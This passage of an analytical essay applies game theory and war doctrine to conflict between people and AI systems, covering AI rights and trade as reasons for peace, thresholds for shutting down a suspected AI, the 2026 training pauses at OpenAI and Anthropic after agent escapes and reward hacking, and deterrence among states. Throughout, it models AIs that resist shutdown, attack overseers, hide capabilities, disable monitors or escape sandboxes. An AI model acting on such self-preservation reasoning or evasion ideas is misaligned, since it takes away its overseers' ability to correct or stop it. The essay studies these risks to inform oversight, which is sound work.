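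The conclusion follows from the table, but the table assumes a very large first-strike advantage. Each side can get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, while peace produces only 6,000 in total. As with Fearon's gunslingers, no division of the benefits would make both sides prefer peace to attacking first.

If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, peace would be a second stable outcome. Each side would then wait as long as it thought the chance of being attacked was below one in three. This kind of game is called a stag hunt or an assurance game, and good evidence of peaceful intentions can prevent a war in it. Such evidence is useless in the original game, because an AI that was certain people would leave it alone would attack them while they were off guard.

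An AI with a lead in only one domain might well prefer peace. If a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, a failed one nothing, and peace 3,000, then attacking is worth less on average than peace when the chance of success is below 60%. But peace is stable only if both sides prefer it. If people still gain 5,000 by shutting down a peaceful AI, they will do so, and an AI that expects this will fight, because fighting is worth 1,000 and being shut down is worth nothing.

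Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation could be an assurance game, or a game of chicken, in which each side tries to make the other back down. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists often use it to model conflicts without law and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to design remedies for the dilemma, but it isn't evidence that people and AIs will face one. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* said the two sides "will be trapped" in the dilemma, while the published version says they will "likely" be.

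### Trust or preempt

In Saklakov's game, people can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. He describes most of the payoffs in words.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust the AI** | High for both | Very low for people; the AI gets the value of a takeover |
| **People shut it down first** | Moderate for people; zero for the AI | Low for both |

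He concludes that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing from a confrontation. People would expect a trusted AI to turn on them, so they would shut it down first, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to hold back. Peace is possible if fighting would leave the AI worse off.

This claim is slightly too strong when the AI would neither gain nor lose by cooperating. If it does cooperate, people do best by trusting it, so cooperation and trust form an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

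A more serious problem is that the AI faces the same risk of shutdown whether or not people trust it. The AI in his main example faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step. If it loses 10 steps of reward by taking over, fighting is worth 89 and cooperating 50.25, so it fights. But if people who trust an AI never shut it down, cooperating is worth 100, and the AI prefers peace. However patient the AI is, if it faces no risk of shutdown, it loses reward by taking over and gains nothing, so peace is always an equilibrium when people trust it completely.

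But the trust would have to be nearly complete. In this example, the AI cooperates only if the risk of shutdown is below about 0.12% per step, or roughly 12% over 100 steps. Few companies could honestly promise so low a risk to a model they were still testing.

Saklakov's AI fights only because it might be shut down, whereas Salib and Goldstein's also wants the resources that people control. If a takeover doubled the AI's reward per step, the takeover would be worth 188, and even complete trust would not prevent it. People could reassure an AI that was only afraid of them, but if it also wanted their resources, they would have to offer it more or make its attack less likely to succeed.

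### Disagreement about who would win

Both models assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain. Goldstein drops this assumption and applies Fearon's bargaining model.

Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. If both sides give the AI a 50% chance of winning, each expects to get 40% of the resources from a war, so both could do better with a deal. But if the AI puts its chance at 50% and people put it at only 10%, the AI will insist on at least 40% and people on at least 72%. Those shares add up to 112%, so no deal can satisfy both. When war would destroy 20% of the resources, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%.

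Besides the lack of any earlier conflict to learn from, Goldstein points to unfamiliar ways of fighting. He expects a conflict with AI to depend more on access to information and control of networks. Biological weapons might do nothing to software, and an AI might make decisions far too fast for people to follow. Its developers can't read its plans from its internal workings, and it may behave differently outside their tests. People who assume that AI is docile may even put their own chance of winning at 100%.

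He recommends war games, better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict, and more research into how AI systems work internally. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence more as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. These measures would help, but an AI with an advantage in cyberattacks would have a strong reason to hide its strength, because its best proof would be the security flaws it had found, and its overseers would fix them as soon as it revealed them. Japan had much the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904.

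### Growing power and the off-switch

If AI systems keep improving, people lose relative power, which gives them a motive for a preventive attack. Goldstein is most worried about sudden jumps in AI capability, especially if AI systems help to build better ones. Fast growth leaves people less time to find allies, improve their defences or negotiate.

Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how large a jump in power would have to be to make war unavoidable. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, a single upgrade that raised the AI's chance of winning from 10% to 40% could be enough, while two upgrades of 15 points each, with time to bargain in between, might not be. However, people can decide whether to train the next model, whereas Germany in 1914 couldn't stop Russia from building railways. Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in capability and limiting the use of AI to improve AI.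 Companies racing each other would have to accept the cap too.

People and an AI could have a preventive motive at the same time, unlike two rival states. People may fear that AIs in general are growing stronger, while a particular model may fear that a successor will replace it.

Goldstein argues that a natural compromise, letting an AI pursue some of its own goals as long as people can switch it off, would itself shift power. An AI that accepted the switch would become weaker and less able to make people keep their side of the deal. He compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, where control of the high ground would have given either side a military advantage. A deal that let an AI improve itself a little would have the opposite problem of making people weaker.

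The objection is strongest for a switch that one company could use whenever it liked. Saklakov briefly suggests jointly monitored off-switches to keep the risk of shutdown low. If several independent institutions had to agree before using the switch, the AI would have less to fear from any one of them, but stopping it in an emergency would take longer.

### Promises not to delete an AI

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AIs for violence would add little, because a misaligned AI already expects its owner to switch it off. They instead look for ways to make the AI better off. One option they consider is basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals.

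In the example, people still make the AI work for them, but the AI now gets 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The result is peaceful, but oddly, if people stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile, because anything it gives the AI comes out of people's share. The AI must receive more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000, which is possible only if attacking a peaceful opponent was worth more than 4,000 in the original game. If it was worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no set of protections can solve it.

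Even if the promised protections would make peace better for the AI than attacking, the AI may not believe that people will keep the promise. The more generous the protections, the more people would gain by withdrawing them later. If people also expect the AI to become more powerful, they have a reason to withdraw the protections soon.

A company could make a cheaper promise, to preserve a model's weights when it retires the model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the company could use them to run the model again. Storing them costs little compared with running the model, so the company would have little reason to break its word. But a stored model does nothing, so for an AI that wants to change something in the world, being stored is hardly better than being deleted unless the company also says when it will run the model again. Salib and Goldstein make the related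 point that a company forbidden to delete a model could give nearly all its computers to a successor. A retired model also couldn't check whether its weights still existed. People would have nothing to verify, because the AI wouldn't have to do anything in return.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce contracts like this, and each one leaves both sides better off. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts along with the loser.

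In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, so peace becomes stable. They acknowledge that the result is a stag hunt, in which a side that expects an attack should still attack.

How much the two sides can fear each other without attacking depends on how much trade each expects. The last column is calculated from the payoffs using Schelling's rule for when to wait.

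| Trades expected | Value to each side | Waiting is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |
| 6,667 | 20,001 | 94% |

At 1,667 trades, peace is stable only in theory, since almost any doubt would destroy it. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of small private doubts, peace can last only if waiting is the better choice against an opponent who is as likely to attack as not. Here, that takes more than 2,000 trades. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow far beyond this. They add that granting the rights would itself reassure the AI, as a costly signal that people intended to cooperate.

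The model ignores discounting, which its authors think would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series is worth only 300, far less than the 5,000 from attacking immediately. The factor would have to be above 0.9994 for trading to be worth more. An AI making thousands of deals a day could easily be that patient from one deal to the next, but the risk of shutdown has the same effect as discounting. Even if the AI valued the future fully, a shutdown risk of more than 0.06% per trade would make attacking worth more than trading.

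An AI that knew when it would be replaced would be even harder to keep at peace. Salib and Goldstein note that the cooperative result requires a series of trades with no fixed end. With only 1,000 trades left, the AI could expect a payoff of 3,000 from trade and 5,000 from a surprise attack. Contract rights would therefore give a model awaiting retirement little reason to stay peaceful unless it could keep trading afterwards. The right to sue might deter a company from deleting the AI, though someone else would have to bring the case once it was deleted.

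An AI has more reason to trust these rights than a promise not to delete it, because people would lose future trade by taking the rights away. People would still control the courts and the legislature, so they could revoke the rights anyway. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

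People could verify part of the AI's side of the bargain, for example by testing a vaccine before paying for it, but they would find it much harder to tell what the AI was doing with the computing power it had earned. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs broad rights to privacy and to improve or copy themselves. They would make the other rights conditional on an AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, which someone would have to monitor. Saklakov warns that working out whether a complex AI would gain from a confrontation may take more computation than anyone can perform. His evidence concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out useful tests of particular systems.

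Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved people with similar abilities, and Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose for AIs will do little good once people have nothing worth selling.

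They think that point is further off than it seems, because of comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at every task could still gain by paying them to do the less valuable work. This is a good argument that trade would be worth something to the AI, but it doesn't show that trade would be worth more than taking the land, energy and computers that people were using.

Redwood Research's proposal to pay AIs that disclose their misalignment needs less legal change, and paying through a foundation makes the promise easier to believe. But the company can't easily check that the AI has reported everything it knows. Payment might also tempt a harmless AI to make a false confession.

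### More than two players

A real conflict would involve many AIs and many human institutions. Salib and Goldstein defend their two-player model by arguing that the first human-level AI may have no rivals. Millions of copies of it with the same goals could act as one, and it might draw investment away from other systems. That is possible, but several companies are trying to build human-level AI, and their systems needn't share goals.

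AIs with different goals may find it hard to act together. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling, in which a mob of twenty can't overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. He suggests building AIs on a wide range of designs to make coordination harder, but thinks poorly coordinated AIs could still wage something like a guerrilla war.

Saklakov expects extra players to make peace less stable. One AI might attack people early to get ahead of another AI, and rival human groups might compete for an AI's loyalty. He conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a single AI with nothing to lose from a confrontation could draw everyone into conflict. But people might shut that AI down with help from other AIs that preferred peace.

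Whether an AI and its overseers could attack out of mutual fear depends on the overseers' ability to tell AIs apart. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 2% chance of attacking, and people would respond to any attack by shutting down all of them. The chance of at least one attack is then about 18%, and each AI risks being shut down mostly because of what the other nine might do. A peaceful AI could therefore have good reason to fear people even if it trusted their intentions towards it. Overseers would remove much of that fear if they could identify the attacker and had promised beforehand to spare the rest.

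Promises are also harder to make when there are many parties. A company can promise not to shut down its AI, but a government can order it to, and a new owner may not feel bound by the promise. An AI can't make promises for its successor either. This is an argument for putting such promises into law, which binds companies and their later owners, although a legislature can still change the law.

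## When should a merely suspected AI be shut down?

Overseers who have promised to spare peaceful AIs must still decide whether to shut down one they merely suspect. A shutdown is preemptive if, for example, they have caught the AI disabling its monitors, and preventive if they only fear what its next version could do. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007) adds a weaker motive, precaution, in which a government attacks in case a threat emerges one day.

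### Legal and moral tests written for war

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This became known as the Caroline test, and very few first strikes could pass it. In 1914 Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, took the looser view that a state may act while it still has time to protect itself. Gray thinks Root was really permitting preventive war.

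The philosopher Michael Walzer took a position between these two in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He would allow a first strike against an enemy that clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, if waiting would greatly increase the risk. The enemy's attack need not be imminent, so Israel's strike in 1967 was justified by this standard. A rival's growing power is not enough by itself, so Germany's preventive motive in 1914 would not justify a first strike.

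An AI that was disabling its monitors would probably meet Walzer's standard. It would meet Webster's only if the overseers had no time to try anything milder, such as cutting its network connection. An AI that had merely become very good at cyberattacks would meet neither standard.

Neither standard suits an ordinary shutdown. Both were written to excuse lethal, irreversible acts that are normally crimes. A company that switches off its own model usually breaks no law, loses some money, and can restart the model from its saved weights. If it had to wait until an attack was imminent, it would take a large risk to avoid a small financial loss.

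The standards matter more when a shutdown is harder to reverse or hurts other people. Deleting the weights is permanent. Switching off a system that hospitals depend on could kill patients. Shutting down much of the internet to reach hidden copies of an AI, one of the last resorts Vermeer examined, would harm millions of people. If an AI had interests that mattered morally, deleting it would need a justification even if it harmed no humans.

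For drastic steps like these, Gray's criteria for preventive war are a better guide than imminence. He would require that other measures are expected to fail, the danger is intolerable, the benefits far exceed the losses, and success is very likely. He also prefers a raid to an invasion, which suggests pausing an AI before considering deletion. But he asks only that intelligence be "good enough", without putting a number on it.

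### The shutdown threshold

Let q be the chance that an AI will attack if its overseers leave it running, L the loss from an attack, and S the loss from a shutdown. Leaving the AI on causes an average loss of q × L, so a shutdown that is certain to work is worthwhile once q exceeds S/L. With values invented for illustration, L = 1,000 and S = 1, that threshold is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shutdown attempt fails with probability f. A hostile AI that survives the attempt still attacks. An AI that would otherwise have stayed peaceful attacks with probability a, because it has learned that people are trying to switch it off. The average cost of an attempt is then:

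S + f × [q + a × (1 − q)] × L

The overseers should try to shut the AI down only if this is less than qL, which means:

q > (S/L + f × a) / (1 − f × (1 − a))

If 10% of shutdown attempts fail and a failed attempt provokes half of the peaceful AIs, the threshold is about 5.4%, more than 50 times as high as when the shutdown is sure to succeed. The table varies only the failure rate.

| Chance that shutdown fails | Suspicion needed to justify it |
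|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |

Provocation causes nearly all of this increase. With a 10% failure rate and no provocation, the threshold would be only 0.11%. The loss from the shutdown itself has little effect by comparison, since raising S from 1 to 10 would move the 5.4% threshold only to 6.3%. Overseers therefore gain more from making a shutdown reliable than from reducing the loss it causes.

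The threshold for shutting down a suspected AI would be lower if provoked AIs attacked before they were ready and so did less damage. If an otherwise peaceful AI did only a tenth as much harm when provoked, the threshold would be about 0.7%.

Nobody can measure a probability of 0.1%, and, as Goldstein points out, there is no record of past conflicts with AI. In practice, a threshold that low means pausing any AI that its overseers can't show is safe. A company that did this with every model would soon have none running, and the loss from shutdown would then be the whole value of using AI, which is much more than 1. So the 0.1% threshold is reasonable for a short pause but not for a permanent ban.

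### False positives and the value of waiting

Overseers can often look for more evidence before they act. Suppose they think an AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, and they have a test that flags 90% of hostile AIs and 5% of peaceful ones. Out of 1,000 such AIs, the test would flag 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 45 of the 900 peaceful ones, so a flagged AI has a two-in-three chance of being hostile. An unflagged AI has only about a 1.2% chance of being hostile, which is below the 5.4% threshold.

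Trying to shut down every AI immediately would cause an average loss of 56 per AI. Testing first and shutting down only the flagged ones would reduce the average loss to about 21, even though the test misses ten hostile AIs, because 855 peaceful ones would be left alone.

Imminence matters because it removes the time to collect evidence. In this example, the overseers should shut the AI down untested if a hostile AI had more than about a 43% chance of attacking before the test result arrived. The AI could also become harder to stop while they waited. Even with no risk of attack during the test, they should act at once if waiting would raise the shutdown's failure rate from 10% to more than about 41%. Acting for this second reason is preventive, and the reason is close to Walzer's condition that waiting must greatly increase the risk.

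Overseers who can reliably pause the AI avoid much of this dilemma, because they can investigate while it is off. But to see how it behaves, they would have to run it again in isolation, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

If hostile AIs are rare, most alarms will be false. If only one AI in 1,000 were hostile, for example, the same test would be wrong about 98% of the AIs it flagged. Pausing a flagged AI would still make sense if the pause were certain to work, since a 2% chance of hostility is well above the 0.1% threshold, but not if the threshold were 5.4%. The false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 could have started a nuclear war, whereas one about an AI may waste only some hours of computing time.

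Overseers can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes mistook correct warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) for false positives, so the models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have.

### Why an innocent target may be attacked

In the calculations so far, the chance of hostility is fixed, but an AI may decide whether to prepare an attack partly by predicting what its overseers will do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this problem between states. A weaker state chooses whether to develop a powerful weapon, and a stronger rival chooses whether to attack before the weapon is ready.

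If the rival can see what the weaker state is doing, there is no war. The weaker state doesn't start a weapons programme that would provoke an attack, because it knows the attack would come. If the weapon would shift the balance of power too little to be worth a war, the weaker state builds it and the rival accepts it.

Peace is unstable when the weaker state can arm in secret. If its rival attacked only when it had proof, the weaker state would build the weapon and reveal it once it was finished. If the weaker state always armed, the rival would always attack. So the weaker state sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks on ambiguous evidence. Some of those attacks hit a state that has built nothing, even though the rival has reasoned correctly and knows that it might be wrong.

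Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The model explains well why a powerful state might act on weak evidence. It is less useful for explaining why American leaders expected the war to be easy, an expectation that the long occupation proved badly wrong.

They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit an innocent target. The threat of an effective attack deters most targets from arming, but that threat works only if the stronger state is willing to act on slight suspicion. In the shutdown example, suppose the overseers have no evidence either way, and a shutdown that is certain to work is worthwhile even at a 0.1% chance that the AI is preparing an attack. An AI that wants to avoid shutdown can then prepare an attack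 only about one time in 1,000, because the overseers would always shut it down if it did so more often. So about 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would stop an AI that had prepared nothing.

People might accept that error rate for short pauses. An innocent AI would have more reason to object, and if it expected to be shut down whatever it did, it would gain little by staying innocent. Monitoring that can detect hidden preparations for an attack therefore protects people and gives a peaceful AI some protection from baseless suspicion.

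The comparison is weaker if the threat of shutdown can't deter the AI. A model that expects to be replaced next month has less to lose by preparing an attack than a government that could stay in power for years. Training may also have given it habits it can't abandon when they become dangerous.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each paused parts of their own work more than once. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error by rewarding good results.

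| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | An attack by its agents and signs of critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during cyber tests | Some cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape onto the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
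| Anthropic, November | No incident | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's summer pause. One was the attack by its agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The second reason was preventive, because it concerned what Astra could do rather than what it was about to do.

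OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could restart. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Gathering better evidence was also a substantial burden, since OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

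Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers after learning that some of the models had broken into real computer systems. It restarted the tests once the testers agreed to new precautions, such as checking before every test that the model was properly isolated. It also built a detector that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detector.

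Anthropic had acted on weaker evidence in February, when a model in training showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. A later experiment supports treating such cheating as a warning sign. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. But the trained model's misbehavior seemed aimed at getting high scores, which is not evidence of a plan to take power.

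*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported OpenAI's September pause just after the company disclosed the probes. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate incident, an escape on 20 September. That explanation fits the dates better, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

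TechSpot's headline also says that OpenAI's "kill switch" failed. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often shutdown fails, but it is a reason not to assume that shutdown always works. The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training.

OpenAI had promised to restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test those safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found new ways out. The company then fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training. But OpenAI was largely judging its own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from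 the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, in this case because of how the model had behaved in tests. An article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and hoped to train it again. Cancelling the release was a mild response to fairly direct evidence, and the company could still reverse it.

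Anthropic's decision to delay training a new model from November to January is the clearest preventive case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It also imposed a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. This wait addresses the danger that models will improve faster than people can learn to control them. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

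That pressure was considerable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, and that Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. A company bears the whole cost of a pause but would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. If it expected to suffer a tenth of that harm, a shutdown that was sure to work would be worthwhile for it only if the chance of an attack were above 1%, ten times the threshold for society. It might also be too willing to attempt a shutdown that could fail, because other people would suffer most of the harm if the attempt provoked the AI.

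These pauses applied to whole groups of models or training runs, and the companies could restart the work. Nobody had to decide that a particular AI intended to attack its overseers. Deciding to shut down a suspected model would be much harder if it were already running services that millions of people used. Amodei has called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

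### Written criteria for stopping

OpenAI's August rules come closest to a rule for preemptive shutdown. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Webster put the burden of proof on whoever acts preemptively, whereas these rules put it on whoever wants the activity to continue, which makes sense when a pause does little harm.

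Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, the decision was up to staff. The difference matters because a fast AI could do a lot of damage while people were still discussing the alert. Guidelines that OpenAI published in late September propose an alert that can pause a training run by itself, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a model that employees or customers are already using.

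OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team would write a dissent, and that the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto. If a new problem undermined the safety argument, OpenAI would start a plan to pause all related runs.

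Giving every reviewer a veto reduces the chance of missing a real danger but increases the chance of stopping a safe run. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a real danger 30% of the time and wrongly stop a safe run 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the danger only 2.7% of the time, but at least one would stop a safe run 27% of the time. But their errors would probably be related, since they would read the same evidence and work for the same company.

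Broader company policies give less guidance on when to switch off a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It also says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because the company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. That precaution resembles the 0.1% rule, but the framework gives no probability at which OpenAI must shut a model down.

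OpenAI's framework defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A shutdown rule would be of little help by that point. A better warning sign is the framework's second level of loss-of-control risk, at which a model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. Passing a test would then do little to reduce suspicion, so there would be less reason to wait for test results before shutting the model down. OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory.

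OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies but lets them set their own thresholds. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar control on high-risk systems. It also lets the European Commission demand that a company reduce the risks of a general-purpose model when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", or that the company withdraw the model from the market. That wording sets a higher standard of evidence than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, as one might expect when a government is overruling a company about a product already on sale.

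## Would states attack a rival's AI project?

A government that distrusts another country's AI project can only persuade, threaten or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, where superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It predicts that the great powers will threaten each other's most advanced AI projects and attack them if threats fail.

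### Two reasons to fear a rival's AI

A government might fear that its rival will build a superintelligence and keep control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage this could bring. A cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure would let the rival subdue others even while their nuclear weapons stayed intact. A way to find every submarine or stop every missile would give it a "strategic monopoly" and leave it free to do as it liked.

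The rival could promise not to abuse this power, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could partly address this by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

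A government might also fear that its rival will build a superintelligence and lose control of it, which would threaten the rival's allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the likely result of a full-speed "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up research only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and people might not be able to follow what was happening.

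Better safety research eases the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no state wants its rivals to lose control, so each has a reason to share what it learns. In the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But an AI that its owner can control is also a more dependable weapon. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of using its AI to dominate others if it keeps control. The chance of one or the other is 60%. Halving the chance of lost control reduces that total only to 55%, so a government with both fears would still have most of its motive to attack.

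### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their prediction mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, starting with the mildest methods.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
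| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage is easy to hide because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a disappointing model may look like bad luck.

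Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence because AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. If every state understands this, none has much reason to spend heavily on a project that others will wreck.

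*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking AI dominance, without any treaty. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. It also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

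An exposed data centre could discourage its owner from provoking rivals, as an exposed city does, or it could invite attack, as Strategic Air Command's crowded airfields did. Which effect it has depends on whether the owner could still retaliate after losing it. Today the owner could, because its spies, hackers and missiles would survive. But a state that came to rely on AI for its cyberattacks might lose its means of retaliation along with its data centres.

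### Seeing progress and drawing a red line

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's AI progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than bombers and missiles, which governments could count. Rendall and colleagues note that capability tests are imprecise and often wrong.

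Delaney expects China to follow American projects fairly well, because the projects' security is too weak to keep spies out. But a government can know exactly what its rival has built and still misjudge what the system will do. He adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China may react too late.

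Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor intelligence makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve that intelligence. This is a good argument for inspections, but it weakens the claim that deterrence already exists, because a state that can't tell which projects are dangerous may attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one.

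Their proposed red line is the start of an intelligence recursion. By their account, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. They answer that in most projections this would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

Delaney also argues that a recursion may have no clear beginning. AI systems could gradually take over research while the leading country slowly enlarged its training runs, so no single step would seem to justify an attack.

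Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas an AI lab that automates a bit more of its research each month looks like a normal business.

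They also suggest that small attacks can show where the line is. Delaney agrees, arguing that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Covert sabotage avoids a confrontation, but it gives a warning only if the victim recognizes it as an attack. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty chips, their government won't learn that it has crossed a line.

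### Stopping a project or only delaying it

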